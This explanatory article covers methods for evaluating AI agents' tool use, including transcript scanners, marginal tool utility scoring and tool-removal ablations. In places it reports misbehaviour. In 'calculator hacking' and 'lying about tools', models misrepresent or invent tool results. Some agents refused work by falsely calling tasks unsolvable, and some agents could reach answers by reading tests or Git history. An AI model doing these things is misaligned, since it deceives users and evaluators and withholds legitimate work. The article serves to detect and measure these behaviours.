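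A run can end early because it hits a limit or because the agent gives up. AISI found that three models wrote long messages of resignation while making fewer tool calls. One message began, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration", and then said that the necessary files were missing. An evaluator who reads such a message should check whether the files were there, because the agent may be right.

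### METR's three kinds of failure

An evaluator who finds a problem must decide whether fixing it is fair. In 2024, METR proposed that this depends on the kind of failure. It used a development set of tasks, on which evaluators improve the agent, and a test set, which provides the final score.

| Kind | Meaning | Example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any tasks | The agent browses the web with shell commands although it has a browsing tool | Fix it and rerun, patch the run, or count it as a success |
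| Real | There is no obvious fix, and the model may not be able to learn the skill easily | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave the failure in the score |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for these tasks but may cause trouble on others | The agent uses one tool too often relative to another | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave any failures that remain |

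Overusing one tool and ignoring better ones are easy to confuse, because an agent that does everything through the shell is doing both. METR classed keeping to a few ill-suited tools as a spurious failure, which an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct. Spurious failures also tend to go in the same direction each time. Using one tool too often is a tradeoff, because the right amount varies by task. An instruction to search less would help an agent on tasks where it searches too much and hurt it on tasks where it searches too little.

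The label matters because the test score is supposed to predict how the agent will do on tasks that the evaluator hasn't tuned it for. A fix that works almost everywhere doesn't spoil the prediction, but a fix that suits only the test tasks makes the score too high. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 test tasks and fails ten others because it spends its whole budget searching. An evaluator who calls these failures spurious may remove the search tool, rerun the ten tasks and report a score as high as 70. One who calls them a tradeoff, and has already tried to fix the problem on the development set, reports 60. (Rerunning only the failures also gives the agent a second chance at each one, so some of the gain could be luck.)

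Many counterproductive tools would be tradeoffs under this scheme, since a tool that hurts on one set of tasks may help on another. But a tool that doesn't work is a bug, and METR always treated bugs as spurious. It also listed mistaken claims of inability as spurious, which would cover Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's responses that it could only provide weather information. However, METR classed a browsing tool that fails to display one particular page as a tradeoff, because adding special code for that page could be overfitting.

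METR called its advice informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall naturally into these groups. Evaluators have since added ways to measure how common a problem is and to check the measurement. AISI's 2025 review still offered "spurious failure" as one possible definition of an issue worth recording, but acknowledged that its data couldn't show which issues would go away with different prompts or a different agent design. To find out, an evaluator would have to change the setup and run the agent again.

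### From logs to a checked scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other organizations, describes how to measure agents' behavior from transcripts. CAISI contributed lessons from its work on finding agents that cheat (CAISI, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*). The paper's main example is refusals in cybersecurity tests, but the same steps work for a suspicion about a tool, such as that agents waste their budget searching documentation.

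The evaluator first collects the logs into a database that can sort them by model, task and score. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs, gave the fields consistent names, and checked that they had the same number of runs for each combination of model and evaluation. When investigating a tool, it is safer to mark incomplete runs than to delete them, because the tool may have stopped them.

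Someone then has to read the transcripts, a step that Dubois and colleagues warn researchers often want to rush. They recommend sampling passes and failures, runs of different lengths, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and successes that look suspiciously short. Reading about five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be enough. The aim is to replace a broad question, such as why the agent did badly, with a sign to look for. For the documentation tool, the sign might be at least three searches in a row whose results the agent never uses.

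A scanner is any automated method of finding such a sign. The simplest scanners search for fixed text. This works well for "command not found", and it worked for B4's refusals because 30% of B4's transcripts contained the same stock apology. It was much less successful when Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which caught a few refusals but missed the many other ways models refused. The researchers instead had a language model read the transcripts and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

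A language model needs careful instructions to scan transcripts well. Some scanner models start doing the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so the prompt should state the job plainly. It should also define each label and give examples that do and don't fit. Scanners sometimes report things that never happened, and asking them to cite the relevant passage reduces this. Dubois and colleagues suggest allowing an "other" label, which can reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

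Evaluators also have to choose how much of the transcript the scanner reads at once. AISI's 2025 review got more reliable results from single messages than from whole transcripts. Dubois and colleagues used whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A scanner can detect a failed call from one message, but judging whether a search was useless requires seeing what came next. Cost matters too, and AISI paid about £30 per scanner to check 90 transcripts of failed attempts.

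The evaluator then compares the scanner's labels with human ones. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really have the problem, and recall is the share of runs with the problem that the scanner flags. Suppose the documentation scanner reads 1,000 runs and flags 100. A person who can't see the scanner's labels checks 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones:

| | Wasted searches | No wasted searches | Total checked |
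|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 48 | 50 |

Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall has to be estimated for all 1,000 runs, because the person checked half of the flagged runs but only one in 18 of the others. Scaling up the counts gives about 80 cases that the scanner found and 36 that it missed, so recall is about 80 out of 116, or 69%. The unscaled counts would give 40 out of 42, or 95%, which is too high. The 69% is a rough estimate, since it depends on just two missed cases. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is 0.74.

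Checking only the flagged runs would not have revealed the missed cases. Overall accuracy can also mislead when the problem is rare. In this example, a scanner that flagged nothing would be right about 88% of the runs.

If the scanner does badly, the evaluator studies its mistakes, rewrites the definitions and tries again. Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples for whether the agent refused, and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. The researchers still found a gap in their definitions when they reviewed the results. Some models had abandoned tasks after claiming that the tasks were unsolvable or the computer environment was broken, so the researchers added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.

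A scanner for wasted searches would probably do worse than the one for refusals. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and one researcher labeled them all. People may disagree about whether a search was wasted, and if they do, several of them should label the same runs. The evaluator should also recheck the scanner after changing the model that runs it. Comparing different methods and reading the runs on which they disagree can also help. Dubois and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which combined three methods.

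The scanner shouldn't have access to whether the agent passed unless it needs that information. If it is more likely to label a search useless when the run failed, its labels will show a false link between searching and failure.

### Calculator hacking

A tool's usage counts can look normal even when the model is misusing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the most common misaligned behavior OpenAI measured in that model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks it under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

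An agent may use its browser to do arithmetic while claiming to have searched the web. In a log, this can look like one successful browser call, with no error or repetition, and it raises the call rate just as a real search would. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare what the model typed into the browser with what it claimed to have done. Otherwise, if the agent does worse when the browser is removed, the evaluator could conclude that it needed information from the web when it only needed a calculator.

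In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured calculator hacking by having GPT-5 Thinking read the last response in each ChatGPT conversation and the reasoning behind it. They found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. At the higher rate, a person would have to read about 2,800 responses to expect to find one case, so reading a small sample by hand would probably miss it. These were ordinary chats, so the rate could be quite different in agent evaluations.

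The researchers had also tried to predict the rate for GPT-5.4 by having it write new responses to old conversations. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real figure, and attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real settings. Tool misuse that is common in real use may therefore rarely appear in a test environment that differs in small ways.

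A related problem that is easier to trace is what OpenAI calls "lying about tools", in which a response misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.4 did this in 206.8 of every 100,000 responses, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2. Evaluators can detect an invented result by checking whether the transcript contains the call that should have produced it.

### Harder tasks cause more calls

Suppose an evaluator has a reliable scanner and finds that runs with many searches fail more often. As with failed calls, the difficulty of the tasks could explain the link. In this invented example, the number of searches makes no difference to whether the agent passes:

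| | Many searches: runs | Many searches: passed | Few searches: runs | Few searches: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All tasks | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would think that heavy searching cut the pass rate by 36 percentage points.

Real data can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, but it did not account for task difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software issues. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks.

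The researchers then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The runs came from different agents, though, and the better agents may simply take more steps. Still, the comparison shows that a long run is weak evidence that something went wrong.

A benchmark's rules can also affect how long failed runs are. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of its four sets of tasks. The exception was a benchmark that ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, which cuts some failures short.

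Comparing repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task gives better evidence, because it holds difficulty and ability fixed. If the failed attempts contain many more searches than the successful ones, there is more reason to suspect that the search tool hurts performance. Even then, an early mistake could have caused both the searching and the failure. Restricting the analysis to runs that used the tool doesn't solve this, since the agent chose when to use it.

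Even real misuse may have little effect on the score. Yang, Liu and Sun built a program that monitored an agent's tool calls and sent reminders or advice when the agent seemed stuck on an unproductive course. They tested four versions of this help with three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks, in a total of 1,350 runs, including runs without help. When the program was right that the agent was stuck, the agent really changed its approach 61.6% to 90.9% of the time. But the agents still fixed about as many bugs as they did without help.

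## Scoring the usefulness of each tool call

Counts of failed and repeated calls show how an agent used a tool, but not whether any particular call helped. Iskandar (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, proposes scoring each call by how much it changed the agent's chance of success. If such scores were reliable, an evaluator could find a counterproductive tool from the transcripts, without running an ablation.

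The score is called marginal tool utility. For the *i*-th call in a run, it is:

Δ(call *i*) = P(task solved | run up to and including call *i*) − P(task solved | run before call *i*)

A tool call's score is the change it makes in the agent's probability of success. If an agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug before it searches the logs and a 45% chance once it has the results, the search scores +0.15. A search that finds nothing scores about zero, or slightly less if the budget is tight. A search that sends the agent to the wrong file has a negative score.

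### Two ways to estimate the score

A direct way to score a tool call is to compare how often the agent passes when it continues from just before the call and from just after it. The evaluator restores the agent and its files to each point, lets the agent finish the task many times, such as 20, and counts the passes. If 6 runs pass from before the call and 9 from after, the call's estimated effect on the pass rate is 9/20 − 6/20 = +0.15.

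This method requires many runs and is imprecise. In Iskandar's experiment, one model made 204 calls to the tools under study in 25 runs. Running 20 continuations on each side of every call would take 8,160 partial runs, and even then chance alone would typically produce differences as large as 0.15.

Iskandar therefore used the second method, a judge model. GPT-5.4 received the call, an excerpt of its result, and the parts of the run before and after the call. It labeled the call "positive" or "non-positive", with a confidence score and a short rationale. The label gives only the sign of the call's marginal utility, which Iskandar argues is enough because a call is useful exactly when it raises the chance of success.

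The sign is less informative for finding a counterproductive tool because "non-positive" covers both harmful calls and calls that made no difference. The judge is also instructed to answer "positive" only when a call clearly helps, so doubtful cases count against the tool.

Iskandar reports no check of the labels against human judgments or repeated continuations. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses a judge model to score the steps of tool-using agents. It checks each score against how often runs that received it went on to succeed, and adjusts scores that don't match. The researchers also checked 100 scored steps by hand. For marginal utility, an evaluator could run continuations for a small sample of calls and see how often the judge got the sign right.

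Once every call has a label, the evaluator can calculate a run's tool efficiency:

tool efficiency = number of calls with positive marginal utility ÷ total number of calls

A run with six calls, two of them useful, has an efficiency of 0.33. Iskandar averages each run's efficiency, so a run with two calls counts as much as a run with twenty.

### The APEX-SWE experiment

Iskandar tested these scores on the observability tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In these tasks, an agent must find and fix a bug using logs and developers' messages, without a failing test to guide it. Engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary log entries for each task and mixed in 10 to 20 lines with symptoms of the bug (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-SWE*).

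The agent has three add-on tools for reading information: Grafana/Loki for logs, Mattermost for developers' discussions, and Plane for tickets and specifications. It also has a shell and tools for searching, reading and patching files and for planning, which Iskandar left in place throughout. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted the 25 public tasks with three different toolsets:

| Add-on tools available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
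|---|---|---|
| Logs, discussions and tickets | 8 of 25 passed | 9 of 25 passed |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The judge then labeled every call to the add-on tools in the runs that had all three. The sign total is the number of positive calls minus the number of non-positive ones:

| Model | Tool | Positive | Non-positive | Sign total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Logs | 52 | 27 | +25 |
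| GPT-5.3-Codex | Discussions | 7 | 42 | −35 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Tickets | 23 | 53 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logs | 26 | 21 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Discussions | 3 | 20 | −17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tickets | 3 | 31 | −28 |

The judge often justified positive labels by citing logs that contained an exact error, or later queries that narrowed the search. It justified non-positive labels by citing irrelevant material, badly formed queries that the agent had to retry, and valid queries that returned nothing.

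Iskandar claims that these totals predict ablation results. Adding a tool with a positive total should raise accuracy, and adding one with a zero or negative total should not. The pass counts fit this claim, since both models did worse without the logs and neither did worse without the discussions and tickets.

Removing the discussion and ticket tools also raised mean tool efficiency, from 0.359 to 0.720 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 0.367 to 0.593 for Gemini. Efficiency rose because the removal eliminated calls that the judge had mostly rated useless, not because the agents got better at using tools. The share of log calls that were useful went from 66% with all three tools to 67% with only the log tool for GPT-5.3-Codex, and from 55% to 53% for Gemini.

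Removing the two tools still reduced calls to add-on tools, from 204 to 87 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 104 to 43 for Gemini, with no measured loss of accuracy. The two tools seem to have added calls without improving results.

### How well the scores predicted the ablation

The prediction rests on very few tasks. An earlier version of *Eta Given Delta* lists the result for each task, which makes it possible to count the discordant tasks, those that a model passed with one toolset and failed with the other. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each discordant task were equally likely to go either way:

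| Tools removed | Model | Passed only before removal | Passed only after removal | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions and tickets | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Discussions and tickets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Logs (the last add-on) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Logs (the last add-on) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 9 tasks with the logs and 6 without them. Without the logs, it failed four tasks it had passed before and passed one it had failed. Even the most favorable case for the log tool, three tasks lost and none gained, would give a p-value of 0.25.

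Combining the two models' results adds only a little evidence, because the models attempted the same tasks. If each task counts once, results were better with the logs on six tasks and worse on one, for a p-value of 0.125. The log tool probably helps, since both models did better with it and the engineers planted evidence of the bug in the logs. But 25 tasks are too few to establish this.

The evidence that the other two tools are useless is even weaker. Removing them changed each model's total by at most one task, but Gemini's total stayed at nine even though four of its tasks changed result. A rough 95% interval for the effect of removal on Gemini is about −16 to +16 percentage points, so the tools could be very helpful or very harmful.

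Those four changes could easily be due to chance. Kottamasu and colleagues ran the older Gemini 3 Pro three times on 100 other observability tasks. It passed an average of 19.7 tasks per run but passed 31 tasks at least once, so at least 17 tasks must have changed result between identical runs.

Iskandar ran each set of 25 tasks twice and reports consistent accuracies, which gives some confidence in the totals. However, the earlier version of *Eta Given Delta* says the experiments were too slow and expensive to repeat often enough for error bars.

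The design also limits what the experiment could show, even with more runs. Iskandar removed the discussion and ticket tools together, so one could have helped while the other hurt. Iskandar had also already guessed, from experience with this kind of work, that the logs would be useful and the other two tools wouldn't. The sign totals agreed with that guess, so the experiment doesn't show that the totals predict anything a knowledgeable person would miss.

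The size of the totals was no guide to the size of the effect either. The log tool had a much higher total for GPT-5.3-Codex (+25) than for Gemini (+5), yet Gemini lost more tasks without it. (The difference is one task, so this is only a failure to find support for the scores.)

The results may not hold for the rest of the benchmark. All 25 public tasks come from six software projects, though Iskandar describes them as representative. Kottamasu and colleagues found that eleven models averaged 40.7% on the benchmark's public tasks and 27.9% on its held-out ones. These averages combine observability tasks with another type. They attribute the gap to the small public sample.

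Despite these weaknesses, the ablation is a useful check on conclusions drawn from transcripts. Kottamasu and colleagues report that every successful observability run they analyzed used at least one add-on tool besides the logs, and they argue that combining sources matters. Yet Iskandar's agents passed at least as many tasks with logs alone. The findings don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks differed. But a tool can appear in every successful run without being necessary for any of them.

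### Why adding up signs can mislead

Iskandar treats a tool as useful if it has more positive calls than non-positive ones, and describes this as equivalent to the sum of its marginal utilities being positive. The two are not equivalent, because counting calls by sign ignores the size of each call's marginal utility.

Suppose an agent calls a documentation search ten times. One call finds the function it needs and raises its chance of success by 0.50. The other nine are slight distractions that each lower it by 0.01:

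| | Calls | Value of each | Sign total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the function | 1 | +0.50 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Slight distraction | 9 | −0.01 | −9 | −0.09 |
| **All calls** | **10** | | **−8** | **+0.41** |

The sign total would lead an evaluator to remove a tool that added 41 percentage points to the agent's chance of success. Search tools are especially likely to have this pattern because an agent often tries several poor queries before finding a good one.

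Adding up only the signs can also make a harmful tool look helpful. Nine calls worth +0.01 each and one worth −0.50 have a sign total of +8 but a true total of −0.41. A tool that usually helps slightly but occasionally ruins a run would look like one of the best in the set.

Calls worth exactly zero count as −1, so a tool that changes nothing gets a lower total each time the agent calls it. The discussion tool could therefore have reached its total of −35 without doing any harm. The judge's confidence scores don't solve this, because they measure how sure the judge is of the sign of a call's value, and it can be very sure of the sign even when the call made a tiny difference.

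### The missing comparison with an agent that lacks the tool

Even perfect marginal utility values for every call would not give the removal effect. Marginal utility compares two moments on the path the agent took, and the agent has the tool at both. The removal effect compares that agent with one that never had the tool and may have taken a different path from the start.

Suppose an agent always begins by querying the logs. It passes 36% of tasks with the log tool and would pass 24% without it. Just before the query, its chance of success is already 36%, because it is about to use the tool. The query then turns out well or badly:

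| Result of the query | Share of runs | Chance before | Chance after | Marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the error | 40% | 36% | 60% | +0.24 |
| Shows nothing relevant | 60% | 36% | 20% | −0.16 |

The average marginal utility is 0.4 × 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.16 = 0. Over 100 runs, the sign total is 40 − 60 = −20. Yet removing the tool would lower the pass rate by 12 percentage points.

The average is zero whatever the numbers are, as long as the agent is certain to make the call. An accurate probability of success already accounts for everything the call might return, so the good and bad surprises cancel out. An evaluator could avoid this by blocking the tool in the continuations that start before the call, but that would be an ablation in the middle of a run.

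A judge model probably doesn't reason this way. Its rationales suggest that it mostly considered whether the output contained something useful, which is closer to what the evaluator wants to know. But it can't observe what the agent would have done instead. For example, the agent might have found the same bug by reading the code rather than the logs, or skipped the discussions and spent the saved steps on something worse.

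The value of an output also depends on what the agent does with it. Kottamasu and colleagues describe a task in which Claude Opus 4.5's first log query returned 15,729 characters. The model narrowed the query until it returned only 264 characters, including the relevant error, and then solved the task. On the same task, DeepSeek V3.2's unfiltered query returned 16,515 characters with a warning that the output was cut short. The model ignored the warning and edited files based on incomplete data. A judge that sees the run only up to the first query has to guess whether the agent will narrow the query or act on incomplete data.

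Scoring each call cannot detect harm that comes from a tool merely being available. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an unneeded tool, most of its wrong answers came without a tool call, so there would be no call to score.

### Scores with a better baseline

Some other methods compare results with and without the tool. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The model has to answer just before the code runs, and again after it has seen the new image and reasoned about it. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, and the value of the tool is the second score minus the first.

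This method scores calls against the known correct answer, so it doesn't require a judge, and it distinguishes harmful calls from useless ones. A call that turns a right answer into a wrong one scores −2. A score of zero can mean that the model was already right or that it stayed wrong, and Feng and colleagues treat these cases differently in training. The call was unnecessary if the model was already right, but it may have been worth trying if the model stayed wrong.

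The comparison works less well for long tasks. A coding agent forced to submit a fix before its first log query would almost always fail, so nearly any later success would count in the tool's favor. The baseline is also an immediate answer, so it leaves out the extra reasoning that follows the tool call, which could account for some of the improvement.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reruns the whole agent with different subsets of its tools and scores each tool by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding the tool over every order in which the tools could be added. This handles duplicates sensibly, because two interchangeable tools each get half the credit. Testing every subset of eight tools would take 256 runs per prompt, but Horovicz reduces this to about 130 by sampling.

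Horovicz measures how similar each answer is to the one the agent gives with all its tools, but doesn't check whether the answer is correct. A tool that ruins the answer would therefore get a high importance score, because removing it changes the answer a lot. Replacing similarity with the task score would fix this and turn the method into a large set of ablations.

### Choosing which tools to remove

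Marginal tool utility is best used to decide which ablations to run first. Scoring it requires only existing transcripts and one short judge response per tool call, whereas an ablation requires running every task again. A mistake in the ranking also does limited damage if the evaluator then tests the tool's removal.

In the APEX-SWE runs, the discussion tool would be the first candidate for removal, because the judge rated only 14% of GPT-5.3-Codex's calls to it and 13% of Gemini's as positive. The case for removing the ticket tool is less clear, since the judge rated 30% of GPT-5.3-Codex's calls to it as positive but only 9% of Gemini's. An evaluator could remove each tool separately and then both, to see whether either one affects performance on its own.

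For this purpose, the share of positive calls is a better guide than the sign total, which grows with the number of calls. The evaluator should also read the few positive calls in case one of them decided the run. Cost is a separate reason to test a tool, since a call can be labeled positive without being worth its cost. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) assess the affordability of web searches separately from their necessity and utility.

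A tool with a good score should still be tested if there are other reasons to suspect it, such as refusals that mention its subject. A poor score is especially weak evidence against a tool that changes files. Iskandar tested only tools that read information, and suspects that an agent without its patch tool couldn't finish the tasks.

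## How to run a tool-removal experiment

Transcripts can suggest that a tool hurts an agent's performance, but confirming it takes an ablation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft US government guidance from January 2026. The steps below follow the order of that guidance, from setting objectives to running the evaluation to analyzing and reporting the results.

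1. State the hypothesis, including the model, the tool, the tasks and the outcome. An example is "Removing the documentation search will raise this model's pass rate on these 100 tasks."
2. Fix the versions of the model and scaffold, the prompts, the budget and the tasks.
3. Define the arms (the conditions to compare) by listing every tool the agent has in each.
4. Remove the tool, including its definition in the prompt.
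5. Verify the removal by checking which tools the model was offered and searching the transcripts for calls to the missing one.
6. Run every task in every arm several times, always from the same starting state.
7. Score every arm with the same grader.
8. Compare the arms task by task.
9. Read the transcripts of the discordant tasks, on which the arms disagree.

### The hypothesis and the pilot

Yang and colleagues' comparison of Claude Code and Codex is a good example because it documents most of these steps in detail. Its aim was to test three conflicting recommendations for coding agents. The first was to provide special tools for handling files, which had raised SWE-agent's score by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. The second was to provide only a shell, since mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified with nothing else. The third was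 to have the agent do everything by writing code, which companies said cut token use by 98–99% when agents worked with outside services. These results came from different scaffolds, models and tasks, so they couldn't show which recommendation was right.

The hypothesis in an early version of the project's code repository, *onlycodes* by hyang0129, is that having Claude Code write a single script instead of making many small tool calls should reduce the number of turns, the cost and the time. It does not predict that the agent will solve more tasks.

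The repository also describes a pilot with five small tasks, each run once per arm. The agent completed all of them in both arms, and writing code cost 32% less than using the default tools. But in one run with the default tools, the agent was denied permission for an action and kept retrying over 13 turns. Leaving out that task reduces the saving to 24%. In the full experiment, the researchers turned off permission prompts in every arm.

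A pilot can reveal this sort of problem, and AISI recommends running one in its protocol for elicitation experiments. Under the protocol, researchers also choose a suitable baseline and a specific type of analysis. AISI's researchers report both positive and negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

### Defining the arms

Yang and colleagues compared three toolsets:

| Arm | Tools in Claude Code | Tools in Codex |
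|---|---|---|
| Default tools | Reading, searching, editing and writing files; a shell; sub-agents | Similar file tools; a shell; a patch tool for editing files |
| Shell only | A shell and read-only browsing tools | The same, with an instruction not to use the patch tool |
| Code execution only | One new tool that runs Python and shell code | The same new tool, with an instruction to use nothing else |

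Only the change from the default tools to the shell arm is a removal. The third arm also adds a tool, so it tests a replacement. The new tool keeps its variables in memory between calls, so the agent doesn't lose much of the saving by reloading its data each time.

In all three arms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code 2.1.139 and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. Switching to mini-SWE-agent for the shell arm would have changed the prompts and the loop as well as the tools.

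An evaluator can easily change the model by accident. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can choose a model by its full name or by a short alias such as "sonnet". The full name is safer because an alias may later point to a newer model. Claude Code can also switch to a fallback model when the first one is overloaded. An evaluator should leave this option off to avoid mixing two models in one arm.

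"Default tools" is also too vague to describe an arm. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default set now leaves out two file-search tools, Glob and Grep, on macOS and Linux. Yang and colleagues list both in their default arm, so someone repeating the experiment with a newer version might test a different toolset without realizing it.

### Hard and soft removal

In a hard removal, the evaluator removes the tool from the scaffold, so the model doesn't see its definition and can't call it. In a soft removal, the tool still works, but the evaluator instructs the model in the prompt not to use it. The evaluator can also leave the definition in place and block any calls.

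| Method | Definition in the prompt? | If the model calls the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hard removal | No | The scaffold has no such tool to run |
| Blocked calls | Yes | The scaffold refuses the call |
| Soft removal | Yes | The tool runs |

Hard removal, which takes the tool's definition out of the prompt, is usually the best test of whether a tool is counterproductive. The definition alone can do harm, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused easy questions because it had a weather tool. Blocking calls or telling the model to avoid the tool leaves the definition in place, so the harm might continue and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the tool is harmless.

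Blocking calls also wastes steps, because the model can still choose a tool that the scaffold will refuse to run. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a guide to its Copilot command-line agent, recommends hiding tools to avoid this. Its example is a benchmarking run in which the user doesn't want the model to even attempt a web search.

The settings for removing tools can be confusing. In Claude Code, `--disallowedTools "Edit"` removes the editing tool, but `--disallowedTools "Bash(rm *)"` keeps the shell and only blocks matching commands. `--allowedTools` lists tools that can run without asking for permission, but doesn't limit which tools are available. `--tools` limits the built-in tools, but doesn't affect tools from MCP servers.

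Changing one setting can also change how another tool works. In Codex, web search normally uses a stored index of pages. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, search switches to the live web by default when the user gives the agent full access to the computer. An evaluator who grants full access to avoid permission prompts could therefore change what the agent can look up. The evaluator can prevent this by setting the search mode explicitly.

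### The audit of Codex's patch tool

Yang and colleagues could use hard removal for Claude Code, but Codex had no setting to turn off its patch tool. OpenAI's reference lists settings that turn off the shell, web search and image viewing, but none for patching files. The researchers therefore added an instruction to the start of the prompt and checked whether the model obeyed it.

In 110 logs of Codex working on the bug-fixing tasks, there were 344 patch events in the default arm, 7 in the shell arm and 4 in the code-execution arm. Those 4 were concentrated in a single task. Codex therefore used the patch tool often when allowed to and almost never otherwise.

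This is good evidence that Codex followed the instruction, although the audit was incomplete. All the logs came from the first of three repeats. With 100 tasks and three arms, each repeat should have 300 runs, so the audit seems to have covered only part of the first repeat. It also counted only recorded patch events, so it would have missed other ways of getting around the restriction.

Even if the model complied perfectly, the soft removal differed from a hard one because the restricted arms still had the patch tool's definition, plus an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues say that their two significant results for Codex depend on the model having complied, and they suggest repeating the experiment with a scaffold that can enforce the restriction.

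If an audit finds leaks, it is safer to keep every run in its assigned arm and report the number of leaks. Discarding the runs with leaks could bias the comparison, because a model may be more likely to use a forbidden tool when a task is going badly. The restricted arm would then look better than it is. If there are many leaks, the evaluator needs a better way to remove the tool.

### Checking that the agent still works

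A tool-removal experiment can go wrong if the agent keeps trying to call the removed tools. When Fan and colleagues left agents with only a shell, Nemotron-3 30B did this, and 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. Its average run length fell from 71 turns to 15, and its success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.4%.

These runs measure what happened when this scaffold lost its tools, but most of them ended early, so they don't show how well the model could have done the tasks with a shell. If the scaffold had responded to calls to missing tools with a list of the available ones, performance might have dropped much less. An evaluator could find this problem before paying for the full experiment by running a few tasks and searching for calls to missing tools.

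The evaluator should also check that removing a tool didn't take away something else. Fan and colleagues' file tools automatically checked Python code for errors after edits. The shell-only agent didn't get these checks, so the experiment measured the combined effect of losing the tools and the checks. The researchers kept two other tools, for planning and for retrieving old outputs, in both arms because they wanted to test those separately.

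### Keeping the arms separate

An agent can create files, install packages and save settings as it works. If these are still there when the next arm starts, they could help or hinder the agent in that arm.

Yang and colleagues prepared each software project and its Python environment once and made this copy read-only. The agent saw what looked like an ordinary folder, but the system stored its changes in a separate layer. The researchers deleted that layer after each arm and started the next with an empty one. This was faster than downloading and installing everything again, and more reliable than Git's reset command, which could not remove files that an earlier arm had added.

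Each run also had a new temporary settings folder containing only the login details and basic settings it needed, so the agent couldn't pick up a saved session from an earlier run.

The researchers also had to stop the agent from looking up the answers, because a project's Git history may contain the real fix for a SWE-bench bug. Before each run, they replaced the history with a single snapshot of the code and deleted the other records, so the agent couldn't find the fix with commands such as `git log`. Otherwise, an arm could have scored higher just because its tools made the agent more likely to look through the history.

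Each run had a 60-minute time limit. At the limit, the scaffold stopped the agent and any programs it had started, and recorded a failure. Counting timeouts as failures is important in this kind of experiment because a slow or distracting tool may cause them. The researchers excluded runs in which the environment itself failed, which is reasonable if such failures are equally common in every arm. An evaluator can check this by counting them in each arm.

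### Adding the tests after the agent has finished

SWE-bench grades a fix by running tests that developers wrote for it. If those tests were in the project while the agent worked, the agent could read them to find out what they check, or change them so that they passed.

Yang and colleagues added the tests only after the agent's program had stopped. The agent could write files anywhere in the project, so they first restored the original version of any file that the tests would modify and deleted any file that the agent had created where a new test file belonged.

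They then checked that the testing program could find at least one test. Without this check, a run with no tests might have counted as a success. If the tests couldn't be added because they conflicted with the agent's changes, the run counted as a failure.

The last rule is strict, and it could affect the arms differently if one toolset led the agent to create more files. An evaluator who uses this rule should report how many failures in each arm came from conflicts, because a difference in where the agents saved their files could otherwise look like a difference in their ability to fix bugs.

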